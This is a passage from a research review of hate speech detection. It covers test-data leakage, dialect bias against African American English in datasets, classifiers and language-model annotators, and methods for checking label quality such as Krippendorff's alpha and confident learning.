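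Both results depended partly on mistakes that let test data into the training. The 2017 system, by Badjatiya and colleagues, learned its numerical representations of words from the whole labelled dataset, including the tweets later used to test it. For the 2018 system, Agrawal and Awekar tripled the number of hateful tweets by copying them before dividing the data into training and test sets, so copies of the same tweet often ended up in both. Arango and colleagues corrected these mistakes, and then also made sure that no user's tweets appeared in both sets.

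| Test | 2017 system (F1) | 2018 system (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| As originally run | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Test data kept out of training | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No author in both training and test data | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Trained on Waseem and Hovy, tested on another Twitter dataset | 47.5 | 47.2 |

The top two rows use three categories (racist, sexist, neither) and the bottom two use only hateful or not, so the rows are not perfectly comparable, but the fall is large. With new authors in the test, the systems caught only 15% and 4% of the hateful tweets. Some of this may be because separating the authors also separates their topics, which makes the test harder still. Systems would face the same difficulty on a real platform, where most of the hate comes from people who are not in the training data.

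Arango and colleagues also tried to repair the dataset. They limited each author to 250 tweets per category and added hateful tweets from the 2017 dataset by Davidson and colleagues. When they trained the systems on this mixture and tested them on the other Twitter dataset, the share of hateful tweets caught rose from about 13% to 64% and 87%. This supports limiting each author's share less strongly than they suggest, because the systems had mostly learned to flag more tweets. Precision for hateful tweets fell to 45% and 48%, and 42% of the tweets in that test set are hateful, so flagging tweets at random would have been almost as precise.

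### African American English in two datasets

A keyword search can also over-represent a dialect. People use some of the terms on the Davidson dataset's word list far more often than others, and several of the common ones are everyday words in African American English (AAE). The dataset therefore contains many tweets in AAE, and many of these include words that annotators tend to find offensive.

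Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, measured how dialect correlates with labels in the Davidson and Founta datasets. Neither dataset records the race of the people who wrote the tweets, so they estimated dialect from the text with a model by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, who had collected tweets with location data from across the United States and matched them to census figures for the neighbourhoods they came from. Blodgett's team then identified words used more in areas with more Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents, and trained the model to estimate how much of a tweet's language is associated with each group. For each tweet, the model gives the probabilities of African American English (AAE) and of what researchers call white-aligned English.

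The correlations between the AAE probability and the annotators' labels were as follows, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Dataset | Label | Correlation with AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Hate speech | −0.06 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 0.42 |
| Davidson | Neither | −0.41 |
| Founta | Hateful | 0.14 |
| Founta | Abusive | 0.36 |
| Founta | Normal | −0.31 |

African American English (AAE) correlates strongly with the offensive and abusive labels. Annotators of the Davidson dataset were, if anything, slightly less likely to call an AAE tweet hate speech. In the Founta dataset, the correlation between AAE and the hateful label drops from 0.14 to 0.05 after removing tweets that contain the N-word spelled with a final "-a", which many Black Americans use casually. No single word accounts for the correlations with the offensive and abusive labels. The labels are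 mainly evidence that annotators find AAE rude, although the study is often cited as evidence that they mistake it for hate.

### From the labels into the classifiers

Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on held-out tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the Davidson classifier labelled 46% of those in AAE offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled abusive, the Founta classifier labelled 26% of the AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of the white-aligned ones. It also labelled as normal 30% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had not considered normal, compared with 4% of such tweets in AAE.

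Overall accuracy did not reveal this. The Founta classifier was about equally accurate for both dialects, and the Davidson classifier was more accurate for AAE (94% against 88%), probably because most AAE tweets in that dataset are labelled offensive and the classifier rarely predicted any other label for them.

Both test sets have the same selection problems as the datasets they came from, so Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 56 million tweets not selected for being abusive. On average, the Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets a 39% probability of being offensive and white-aligned tweets 18.5%. The Founta classifier gave them average probabilities of 25% and 11% of being abusive. This comparison is the source of the widely repeated finding that classifiers are up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive.

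The gap was smaller when measured by self-reported race instead of estimated dialect. In a collection of 5.4 million tweets by survey participants, the average probability of the offensive label was 20% for the 374 Black participants and 13.5% for the 3,184 white ones, a ratio of about 1.5. Many Black Americans write some or all of their tweets in Standard American English, which would narrow the gap.

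### Five datasets and simpler classifiers

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber ran a similar test in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). They trained a logistic regression classifier on each of five datasets, including the one that Davidson and Weber had helped create. They used the Blodgett model to find users who wrote consistently in one dialect, which gave them 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets. The table shows the share of each group that the classifiers assigned to the main negative categories.

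| Training dataset | Predicted label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
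| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The researchers' own dataset, the Davidson data, had the largest disparities. A classifier trained on it showed a clear gap for the hate speech label, although AAE barely correlated with that label in the data. A classifier can apparently make biased predictions even when its hate speech labels have little dialect bias, perhaps because words common in AAE also appear in the tweets labelled hate speech. Feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled the Waseem dataset, but a classifier trained on it still called black-aligned tweets sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones, so choosing more expert annotators did not solve the problem.

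Davidson and colleagues then compared only tweets that shared a particular word, to test whether the gap came from how often each group uses it. The N-word with a final "-a" appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets containing it, the Davidson classifier predicted hate speech slightly less often for black-aligned tweets (58% against 64.5%) and offensive language more often (42% against 35%). Among tweets with the word "bitch", the Founta classifier predicted hate speech for 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones. In most of the other comparisons the gap shrank, and in some it disappeared or reversed. Much of the original disparity therefore comes from a few common words.

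### Bias, or a real difference in content?

These correlations do not prove that the labels are wrong, because fair annotators would produce the same ones if tweets in AAE really contained more abuse. In a footnote, Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is equally toxic across dialects, and say that checking this would require a deep understanding of how different communities swear. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out real differences, but they expected white-aligned tweets to contain more racism, since white people often direct racist abuse at Black Americans. Accurate labels for racist hate speech should therefore have produced a gap in the other direction.

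The dialect estimate is another weak point. It measures a tweet's language, and in the survey data its correlation with whether the author is Black was only 0.21. It may also be partly circular, because the Blodgett model identifies AAE by its vocabulary. If that vocabulary includes swear words that annotators react to, the estimate will correlate with their labels even if they don't react to the rest of the dialect.

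In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) tried to separate content from dialect. They used a statistical model to sort the words of 75,023 tweets from the Founta dataset into 30 topics. The vast majority of topics had little connection with African American English (AAE). The exception was casual swearing, which made up more than half of the expected content of a tweet with an 80% probability of being in AAE. This topic was also common in tweets labelled abusive. One typical tweet complained about "dusty ass mississippi", which insults a state rather than a person. Another topic, which mixed swearing with personal attacks and pornography, was also common in tweets labelled abusive but slightly less common in AAE.

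So AAE tweets in this dataset do contain more of a certain kind of swearing. Whether the "offensive" label is an error depends on what "offensive" means. If it covers any profanity, the label for the Mississippi tweet is correct, and a platform that used the label to enforce a hate speech rule would be at fault.

### Which features of AAE matter

If swearing drives the errors, replacing the swear words should remove most of the errors. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*, tested this on two BERT-based classifiers, one trained on the Davidson dataset and one on the Founta dataset. They replaced the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass" and "man" for the N-word.

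| Classifier and label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 96% | 64% |
| Davidson, hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta, abusive | 68% | 51% |
| Founta, hateful | 28% | 5.5% |

After rewording, the Founta classifier labelled almost none of the tweets hateful, which fits the earlier evidence that this label depended on one word. But the Davidson classifier still called 64% of them offensive, more than twice its rate of 28% for the full set of 50,000 AAE tweets. Leftover swearing probably explains some of this, since Harris and colleagues checked 50 reworded tweets by hand and found that only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. The substitutes can also lead to a more severe label, as with one tweet about "relationship or man problems" that went from offensive to hate speech.

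They also tested grammar, by searching for phrases typical of four features of AAE:

- special auxiliary verbs, such as "finna" for something about to happen
- habitual "be", as in "I be at the office by 7:30"
- markers before the verb, such as "ain't"
- multiple negation, as in "don't want no teacher yelling at him"

None of the four features made much difference. The Davidson classifier called between 25% and 29% of the tweets with each feature offensive, about the same as for AAE tweets overall. Harris and colleagues conclude that grammar has little influence, but they compared AAE tweets only with other AAE tweets. They suggest that future work compare the same sentence in AAE and Standard American English, which would be a fairer test. Their multiple negation group also had only 138 tweets. *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English* (2025) argues that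 efforts to reduce bias often neglect AAE's grammar in favour of its vocabulary.

### Telling annotators about the dialect

The best evidence that annotators cause some of the problem is an experiment by Sap and colleagues in the same paper. They paid 334 online workers, about three quarters of them white, to say whether tweets were offensive to them and whether the tweets could offend anyone. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw a note about the author's likely race. Five workers in each group rated each of the 1,351 tweets.

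Workers who were shown neither the dialect nor the author's likely race said that AAE tweets could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. This fell to 33% when they saw the dialect and 30% when they saw the likely race. They found the tweets personally offensive in 27% of ratings with neither piece of information, 23% with the dialect and 18% with the likely race. For personal offence, only the effect of race was statistically significant.

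The text of the tweets was the same in all three groups, so a difference in content cannot explain the change. The correlations alone could not rule that out. Most datasets come from annotators who see only the text. They have to guess who is speaking, and they find AAE more offensive than they do when they know.

The experiment has a serious weakness, though, because the researchers told the two informed groups outright that certain words, including the N-word with a final "-a", are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Workers may have changed their answers because the researchers had more or less told them to, or because they did not want to seem prejudiced, a possibility Sap and colleagues raise. The results also do not show which answers were right. Some posts in AAE are hateful, and Harris and colleagues point out that Black women and Black LGBT people face abuse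 from within their own community. An annotator who has learned to excuse the dialect might excuse some of that abuse too. Even with the extra information, workers thought that about a third of the AAE tweets could offend someone, so either the instructions removed only part of the bias or many of the tweets really were rude.

### Language models and AAE

Large audits of dialect bias in newer hate speech datasets are hard to find. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, an October 2026 review by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, still takes its figures on AAE from the two 2019 papers. The review, two of whose authors work for the vendor Tuteliq, rightly points out that a shortage of data cannot fully explain these figures, because AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most training data.

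Recent work has examined language models as annotators. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on the results. The classifiers assigned AAE tweets to negative categories more often than tweets in Standard American English, and had a higher false positive rate for AAE. Replacing human annotators with these models therefore did not remove the bias.

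Dialect also affects language models that judge posts directly. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) found that adding dialect features to a text changed models' hate speech verdicts more often than explicitly stating the speaker's identity did. Larger models were more robust, so current models may do better than those in the study.

Two other studies suggest that language models handle AAE poorly in general, though neither is about hate speech. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during training to steer it towards what people prefer. These were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences for AAE texts, and often ranked them below equivalent texts in White Mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open-weight models tended to continue AAE text in Standard American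 English. Grammar was the strongest trigger, especially multiple negation such as "ain't nobody", the feature for which Harris and colleagues had the fewest tweets. If the same holds when language models moderate posts, correcting for swear words will not be enough to remove the bias against AAE.

Okpala and Cheng also told the language models about the dialect in the prompt, as had been done earlier with human annotators. This information had lowered the share of AAE tweets that people judged offensive, but it raised the share that the models placed in the negative categories.

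## Quality assurance for labels

Many of the faults that auditors found in hate speech datasets arose when people chose and labelled the posts. Designing the labelling process carefully prevents some of these faults, and checking the finished labels can catch others. Dataset creators can also have a language model label the posts, which is much cheaper but introduces other mistakes.

### What the labels are for

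A labelling project should start with a written definition of hate speech and a purpose. A platform enforcing its policy needs to know whether a post breaks that policy, while a researcher studying how people perceive hate needs to know what each person thinks of the post. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call labelling by one shared rule prescriptive, and labelling that records each annotator's own view descriptive. They argue that most datasets are neither, because their creators don't say whether they want annotators' opinions. The resulting labels mix rule and opinion and are not much use for either purpose.

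In an experiment to show how instructions affect labeling, 60 annotators labeled the same 200 tweets from the 2017 dataset by Davidson and colleagues. One group of 20 judged whether each tweet felt hateful to them personally. Another 20 applied detailed guidelines, and the last 20 had only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

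| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The annotators who were given a short definition of hate speech agreed with each other no more than those who gave their own opinions. This is worrying because many datasets were labeled by annotators who had little more than a definition.

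For moderation, prescriptive labelling is the natural choice, as both Röttger and colleagues and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) say. Its main difficulty is that somebody has to choose the rule, and may choose badly if the people whom hate speech targets have no say in it. Descriptive labelling avoids this choice but needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post to represent a population's views. It also makes mistakes hard to spot, since an odd label may be an honest opinion. (Annotators' backgrounds affect their labels under either approach.)

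### Guidelines, training and a pilot

Good guidelines explain how to choose between labels and give examples, especially of borderline cases. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) describes a study in which annotators labeled German comments on political parties' TikTok videos. They had difficulty separating hostility to immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. All six annotators in one round considered "But most of those who 'immigrate' don't work" hostile, but they split four to two over "the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians", which could be an attack on Ukrainians or a remark about a party's platform. Guidelines should settle ambiguous cases like this, but they can't cover every one, and long guidelines take time to learn. A leaked copy of Facebook's guidelines from 2021 was 300 pages long.

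A pilot shows whether annotators can apply the guidelines. In the first TikTok pilot, ten annotators read the written guidelines and answered one question, whether the comment was anti-immigrant. Their kappa was only 0.175. Hakimi and colleagues kept the guidelines but split the question in two:

1. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy?
2. Does it portray these groups negatively?

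A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. In the next pilot, with new annotators, agreement rose to 0.49 on a similar scale. The team had screened these annotators, which may explain some of the rise. But the failed pilot suggests that detailed guidelines are not enough if annotators can skip over the distinctions in them.

Annotator training can be quite short. Student annotators for *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), a dataset of Reddit comments in six languages, practised on two batches of five English threads. After each batch, they met with the researchers to hear feedback and ask questions.

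### Check items, overlap and adjudication

Check items are planted posts with a known answer. Those in the TikTok study told the annotator which answers to select, so anyone who failed them was probably not reading. The team used about ten per 100 comments in the qualifying test and three per 100 in the main round. Of eight recruits, they dropped one for failing the checks and another who passed them but hardly agreed with the others about negative portrayal. Dropping the second person makes sense in prescriptive labelling, but in descriptive labelling it would remove an opinion from the data.

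Several people should label each post, at least in the test set, because individuals differ in strictness. One of the six remaining TikTok annotators called 37% of comments hostile in the main round, while the others ranged from 16% to 29%. For comments about welfare and economic competition, this annotator called 65% hostile and the others 18% to 33%. Each of the 3,800 training comments had only one annotator, so the label on a welfare comment could depend on who received it. For most of the test set, the team used three annotators per comment and rotated through all 20 possible trios, which spread the strict annotator's influence evenly.

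Annotators will still disagree about some posts. A majority vote is the easiest way to settle these disagreements, but it does not show why they occurred. Under a prescriptive scheme, Röttger and colleagues treat each disagreement as a sign that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. An expert can correct the label if an annotator misapplied the guidelines. If the guidelines were inadequate, the dataset creators have to rewrite them and relabel the affected posts.

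Annotators' welfare probably affects the quality of their labels, as well as mattering for its own sake. People who read abuse for hours may become numb to it or stop paying attention, and payment per post rewards rushing. If people targeted by the abuse find the work hardest and leave, the dataset loses their judgment. Hakimi and colleagues warned annotators about the content, let them pause or quit without penalty, and paid them £9 an hour regardless of speed. Schouten and colleagues also let their student annotators stop at any point. Neither team tested whether these measures improved the labels.

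The dataset should come with its guidelines, a description of the annotators and, ideally, each annotator's labels, so that others can challenge the guidelines or combine the labels differently. It also needs rechecking, since new code words appear and old ones change meaning. One way is to have annotators label a fresh sample of posts every few months. Mixing in some old posts and comparing their new labels with the original ones shows whether the annotators or their understanding of the guidelines have changed too.

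### Krippendorff's alpha

Raw agreement is misleading when hate is rare, because two annotators who label nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less than that. Unlike Fleiss' kappa, it also works when some posts have more labels than others, as in the TikTok test set, where some comments had six labels and the rest had three.

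Suppose that two annotators label 100 posts. They both call 5 hateful and 85 not hateful, and they split on the other 10. Raw agreement is 90%, so the observed disagreement is 0.10. Together they gave 200 labels, of which 20 were "hateful" (two for each of the 5 posts and one for each of the 10) and 180 were "not hateful". The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from these 200 differ:

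2 × (20 × 180) / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.181

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.181, or about 0.45. This reflects the annotators' agreement better than the raw figure of 90%, since they agreed on only 5 of the 15 posts that at least one of them called hateful. If they had instead agreed that 45 posts were hateful and 45 were not, and again split on 10, raw agreement would still be 90% but alpha would be 0.80.

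Alpha is often low for this kind of task. It was 0.43 in the main round of the TikTok study and 0.38 in an earlier study of German tweets about refugees. Alpha also becomes unstable when one label is very rare. For one topic in the TikTok data, annotators agreed 92% of the time, but alpha was slightly below zero. That topic had only 12 comments, and the annotators considered nearly all of them harmless, so neither number is very informative.

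### What high agreement does not prove

Annotators can agree and all be wrong. If they all find African American English offensive because they don't know the dialect, Krippendorff's alpha will be high and the labels will still be biased. The kappa of 0.78 under detailed guidelines shows that annotators can apply the same rule consistently, but not that the rule is good. Agreement may also be high only because the posts were easy to label, as Röttger and colleagues point out about datasets made up of clear cases.

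Agreement between raters does not prove that the answer scale works either. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate comments on five-point questions, such as whether a comment calls for violence. Each higher answer should require a more hateful comment than the one below it. On the violence question, the steps were out of order even though the models agreed well (alpha = 0.76). Human ratings had the same problem on some questions, which is why the original dataset's creators reduced the genocide question from five answers to two.

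Low agreement is also ambiguous. In prescriptive labelling it is a warning, but in descriptive labelling it may accurately reflect a divided public.

### Finding wrong labels

Once a dataset exists, its creators can use a classifier to find labels that are probably wrong. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed a widely applicable method, which works as follows for hate speech:

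1. Train a classifier on part of the data and have it predict the rest, then rotate the parts. Every post gets a probability from a classifier that did not train on it.
2. Take all the posts labelled hateful and average their predicted probabilities of being hateful. This average is the threshold for hate. Calculate the threshold for "not hateful" from the other posts in the same way.
3. Mark a post as suspect if its predicted probability for the other label reaches that label's threshold. (If it reaches both thresholds, the higher probability decides.)
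4. Count the suspect posts of each kind and scale the counts to the size of the dataset, which gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong in each direction.
5. Remove the suspect posts and train the final classifier on the rest.

Suppose the classifier gives posts labelled hateful an average hate probability of 0.7. A post labelled harmless is then suspect if its hate probability is 0.8. Separate thresholds for each label help when hate is rare, because a classifier may seldom give even clearly hateful posts a high probability.

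Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the post's true category. This is plausible for animal photographs, where people confuse leopards with jaguars more than with bathtubs, but much less plausible for hate speech, because annotators mislabel harmless posts more often when they are in African American English (AAE). *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) therefore trains a separate classifier and sets separate thresholds for each group. The method was tested on 10,000 artificial data points from two groups, with wrong labels on 40% of the positive cases in the smaller group and 20% of the negative cases in the larger one. It found more of the errors than ordinary confident learning, with fewer false alarms, and the improvement was greatest for the smaller group. The paper also reports better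 results on hate speech data.

Comparing labels with a classifier's predictions can't find errors that annotators make consistently, because the classifier learns those errors too and its predictions match the wrong labels. Automatically removing posts where the two disagree also discards some correctly labelled implicit hate that the classifier misses. Having a person review these posts is slower but keeps the correctly labelled ones in the data.

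Comparing the labels on duplicates is a simpler check. If the same text appears twice with different labels and no difference in context, one label must be wrong. Showing an annotator the same post twice, some days apart, tests whether that person is consistent. After checking the labels, the creators should remove the copies, which could otherwise end up in both the training and test data. The TikTok team removed more than 32,000 duplicate comments.

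### The HateXplain review

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir et al., 2025) used experts to check disputed labels in HateXplain, a popular dataset of about 20,000 English posts labelled as normal, offensive or hate speech. The classifier's predictions differed from the labels for 597 of 1,922 test posts (31%). Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reviewed these posts and judged the labels of 335 problematic. Some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group, and some labelled hate speech had no clear target. The line between offensive language and hate speech was also inconsistent.

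If the reviewers are right, at least 17% of the test labels are doubtful. The true figure could be higher, because they checked only the disputed posts and not the other 1,325, where the classifier may have learned the annotators' mistakes. Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 335 may be legitimate disagreements.

Removing the 335 posts from the test set raised accuracy from 70% to 81%. This is weak evidence that the classifier is better than it seemed. The classifier had been marked wrong on all of them, so removing 335 of the disputed posts at random would have raised accuracy at least as much.

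A better review also includes posts that nobody disputes and hides the original labels from the reviewer. In a smaller review of this kind by Hakimi and colleagues, an expert relabelled 120 of their test comments without seeing the annotators' labels and agreed with the majority on 88%. The expert agreed with 96% of the unanimous labels, so a few of those may be wrong too.

### Errors and real disagreements

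Schouten and colleagues tried to find out how many disagreements between annotators are mistakes. Their annotators read each Reddit comment in its thread and answered detailed questions about what it implied, including whom it was about and whether it concerned a group's circumstances, nature or behaviour. Agreement looked poor, with an average kappa of 0.42 on whether a comment was potentially toxic and lower values for most of the detailed questions.

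The annotators then reviewed 47 English comments and sorted their disagreements. Some were errors that they corrected once they saw the other answers. In other cases, the answers were different but compatible. For example, one comment blamed Turkey's president for turning the country toward Islam and linked this to talk of an earthquake as divine punishment. One annotator recorded the harm to Muslim Turks and another recorded the president's behaviour, and the comment contained both. Other disagreements reflected a real difference of interpretation. When a comment accused "them" of lying and called it a terrible look for Israel, one annotator took "them" to be Israel's supporters, including its people, while the others took it to be the state. Many hate speech policies would treat these readings differently.

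| How the annotators' answers compared | Whom the comment is about | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Identical from the start | 68% | 38% |
| Different because of an error | 6% | 11% |
| Different but compatible | 11% | 23% |
| Different but reasonable interpretations | 13% | 15% |
| Unresolved | 2% | 13% |

Errors therefore explained only a minority of the disagreements on both questions, and an adjudicator who treated every minority answer as a mistake would have discarded many valid answers. But the sample is small and favourable, because it includes only comments whose annotators already agreed that there was a toxic implication. It therefore doesn't show how often errors explain the more basic disagreement over whether a comment is toxic. The annotators were also judging their own answers and may have been generous.

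### Language models as annotators

Hakimi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language models could replace human annotators. They collected 467,660 TikTok comments and narrowed them down to 25,974 that mentioned immigration. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, labelled all of them using the same guidelines and two questions as the human annotators, who labelled 5,000. The team then trained small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the human majority label on comments not used in training.

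They also tried active learning, which saves money by labelling only the comments expected to help most. They first trained the classifier on 30 labelled comments. In each of ten rounds, they used it to select 50 more, such as those with the least certain predictions, added their labels and trained it again. The table gives results for one of the four base models they trained, with F1 scores out of 100.

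| Source of labels | Training comments | Labelling cost | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, active learning | 530 | $44 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2, active learning | 530 | $0.57 | 71.4 |
| Humans | 3,800 | $316 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 77.1 |

Classifiers built on three of the four base models did better with the full set of GPT-5.2 labels than with human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. The fourth did better with human labels, scoring 74.0 compared with 71.8. Qwen3.5's labels gave results closer to those from human labels. Active learning was no more reliable than choosing comments at random, perhaps because the team had already filtered out irrelevant ones.

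The comparison is slightly unfair to the human labels because each one used for training came from a single crowd worker, whereas a careful process would use several workers and settle their disagreements. The annotators also rejected 39% of the comments in their sample that GPT-5.2 had labeled hostile, so its labels were not interchangeable with theirs. The experiment shows that, at least for this task, many cheap labels can be more useful than fewer labels from individual crowd workers.

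Classifiers trained on human or GPT-5.2 labels made about two false positives for every false negative, while those trained on Qwen3.5's full set made more than three. In nearly all disagreements between the expert and Qwen3.5, the model had labelled a comment hostile and the expert had not. The model had often treated criticism of policy as hostility, or vague comments as references to immigrants. Both models also flagged far more comments about border control than the human annotators did, although the annotators often disagreed with each other on this topic.

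Classifiers trained on the models' labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Classifiers trained on human labels had a confidence above 90% in 2% to 14% of their errors, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. A platform that sends only uncertain posts to moderators would therefore catch fewer of a classifier's mistakes if it was trained on the models' labels instead of human ones.

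The wording of the question made a large difference. When GPT-5.2 was asked a single question, it labeled 30% of the comments hostile instead of 22%. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) likewise found that small prompt changes strongly affected the labels that 17 language models gave to Bangla posts, and that biased labels were widespread.

### Model annotators by target group

Okpala and Cheng had already found that labels from language models can be biased against AAE. Sachdeva and Boudol tested for bias by target group, using nine models that included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their data came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about each comment they rated. They used a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing that separates how hateful a comment is from how strict its rater is:

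log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold for answer k

Here p_k is the probability that a rater chooses answer k, and p_(k−1) is the probability of the next less hateful answer. A rater with high "severity" is less ready to call something hateful. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the first two terms at values from the human ratings and estimated the severity of nine language models. All nine had lower severity than the median person, meaning they rated things as hateful more readily. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher severity.

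They then added a term for the target group to test whether a model's severity depended on which group a comment targeted. It did in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. Every model rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than expected, and most did the same for comments about Jews. The models generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than expected. For comments about Black people, the more capable models also tended to give lower ratings than expected, while the less capable ones gave higher ratings. A dataset labelled by one of these models could therefore teach a classifier to over-block posts about one group and under-block posts about another, even if the model's labels agreed well with people's overall.

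These differences are measured against human ratings, which may be biased. If raters underestimated the hostility of comments about Muslims, a model that rated the comments correctly would appear to overestimate it. Distinguishing model bias from rater bias would require labels from people who know the groups well, such as the community members who labelled reclaimed slurs for Chance and Chang.

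## Experiments on annotators and the use of their disagreement

Labels depend partly on who gives them. The priming experiment on African American English (AAE) changed what annotators knew about a post's author. Other studies keep the posts the same and compare annotators with different beliefs and backgrounds. Their results matter because most datasets still use the majority label when annotators disagree, and many researchers now think the outvoted labels should be used too.

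### Annotators' beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 American online workers to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black but contained no swear words (e.g. "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference"), five were in African American English (AAE), and five contained swear words but did not attack any group. About 85% of the workers were white and 13% Black, and liberals outnumbered conservatives two to one.

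The workers also answered questions measuring seven attitudes: racist beliefs (such as denying that racial inequality exists), support for unrestricted offensive speech, belief that hate speech does harm, traditionalism, belief in one "correct" English, empathy, and altruism. The table shows how some of these attitudes, and political leaning, correlated with the ratings.

| Annotator's view | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | AAE posts, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
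|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.53 | not significant | not significant |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.47 | not significant | not significant |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | not significant | 0.25 |

People often cite this study for finding that annotators with racist beliefs under-rate anti-Black posts and over-rate AAE. The evidence for the first finding is far stronger. Based on the squared correlations, racist beliefs share about 33% of their variation with ratings of anti-Black posts but less than 1% with ratings of AAE.

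In a second study, 173 workers rated 571 posts, with six workers rating each post. The posts could also contain slurs and swearing. Conservatives did rate posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, especially those with the N-word spelled with a final "-a". The combination of dialect and slurs may matter more than the dialect alone.

The annotators' race made less difference than their beliefs. Black workers rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white workers did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups' ratings of AAE posts did not differ significantly. Recruiting more Black annotators might therefore do little to improve the labels on AAE posts unless those annotators also know and accept the dialect.

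Sap and colleagues asked annotators for their personal opinions, so annotators who had to apply a detailed policy might differ less. But the researchers note that some existing datasets used detailed definitions or deliberately recruited liberal annotators, and auditors still found bias against AAE in some of those datasets.

### Annotators' own groups

People may also judge hate differently when it concerns their own group. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) compared annotators who belonged to a post's target group with other annotators of the same posts. Members tended to see somewhat more hate. The differences were considerable for older people and Mormons, but the pattern did not hold for every group.

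The paper calls this a tendency to overestimate hate, which assumes the outsiders were right. Members may instead notice things others miss. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* describes a comparison in which outside annotators were less likely than a post's own author to pick up implicit references to bullying.

### What a majority vote discards

Suppose that Amina, Ben and Chloe label two comments. All three consider "The refugees are moving in on Monday" harmless. Only Amina, who was once a refugee, considers "Lock up your bikes, the refugees are moving in" hateful. By majority vote, both comments are labelled "not hateful", and a classifier learns to treat them as equally clear cases. The dataset no longer shows that anyone objected to the second comment, or that the person who did had heard this sort of remark before.

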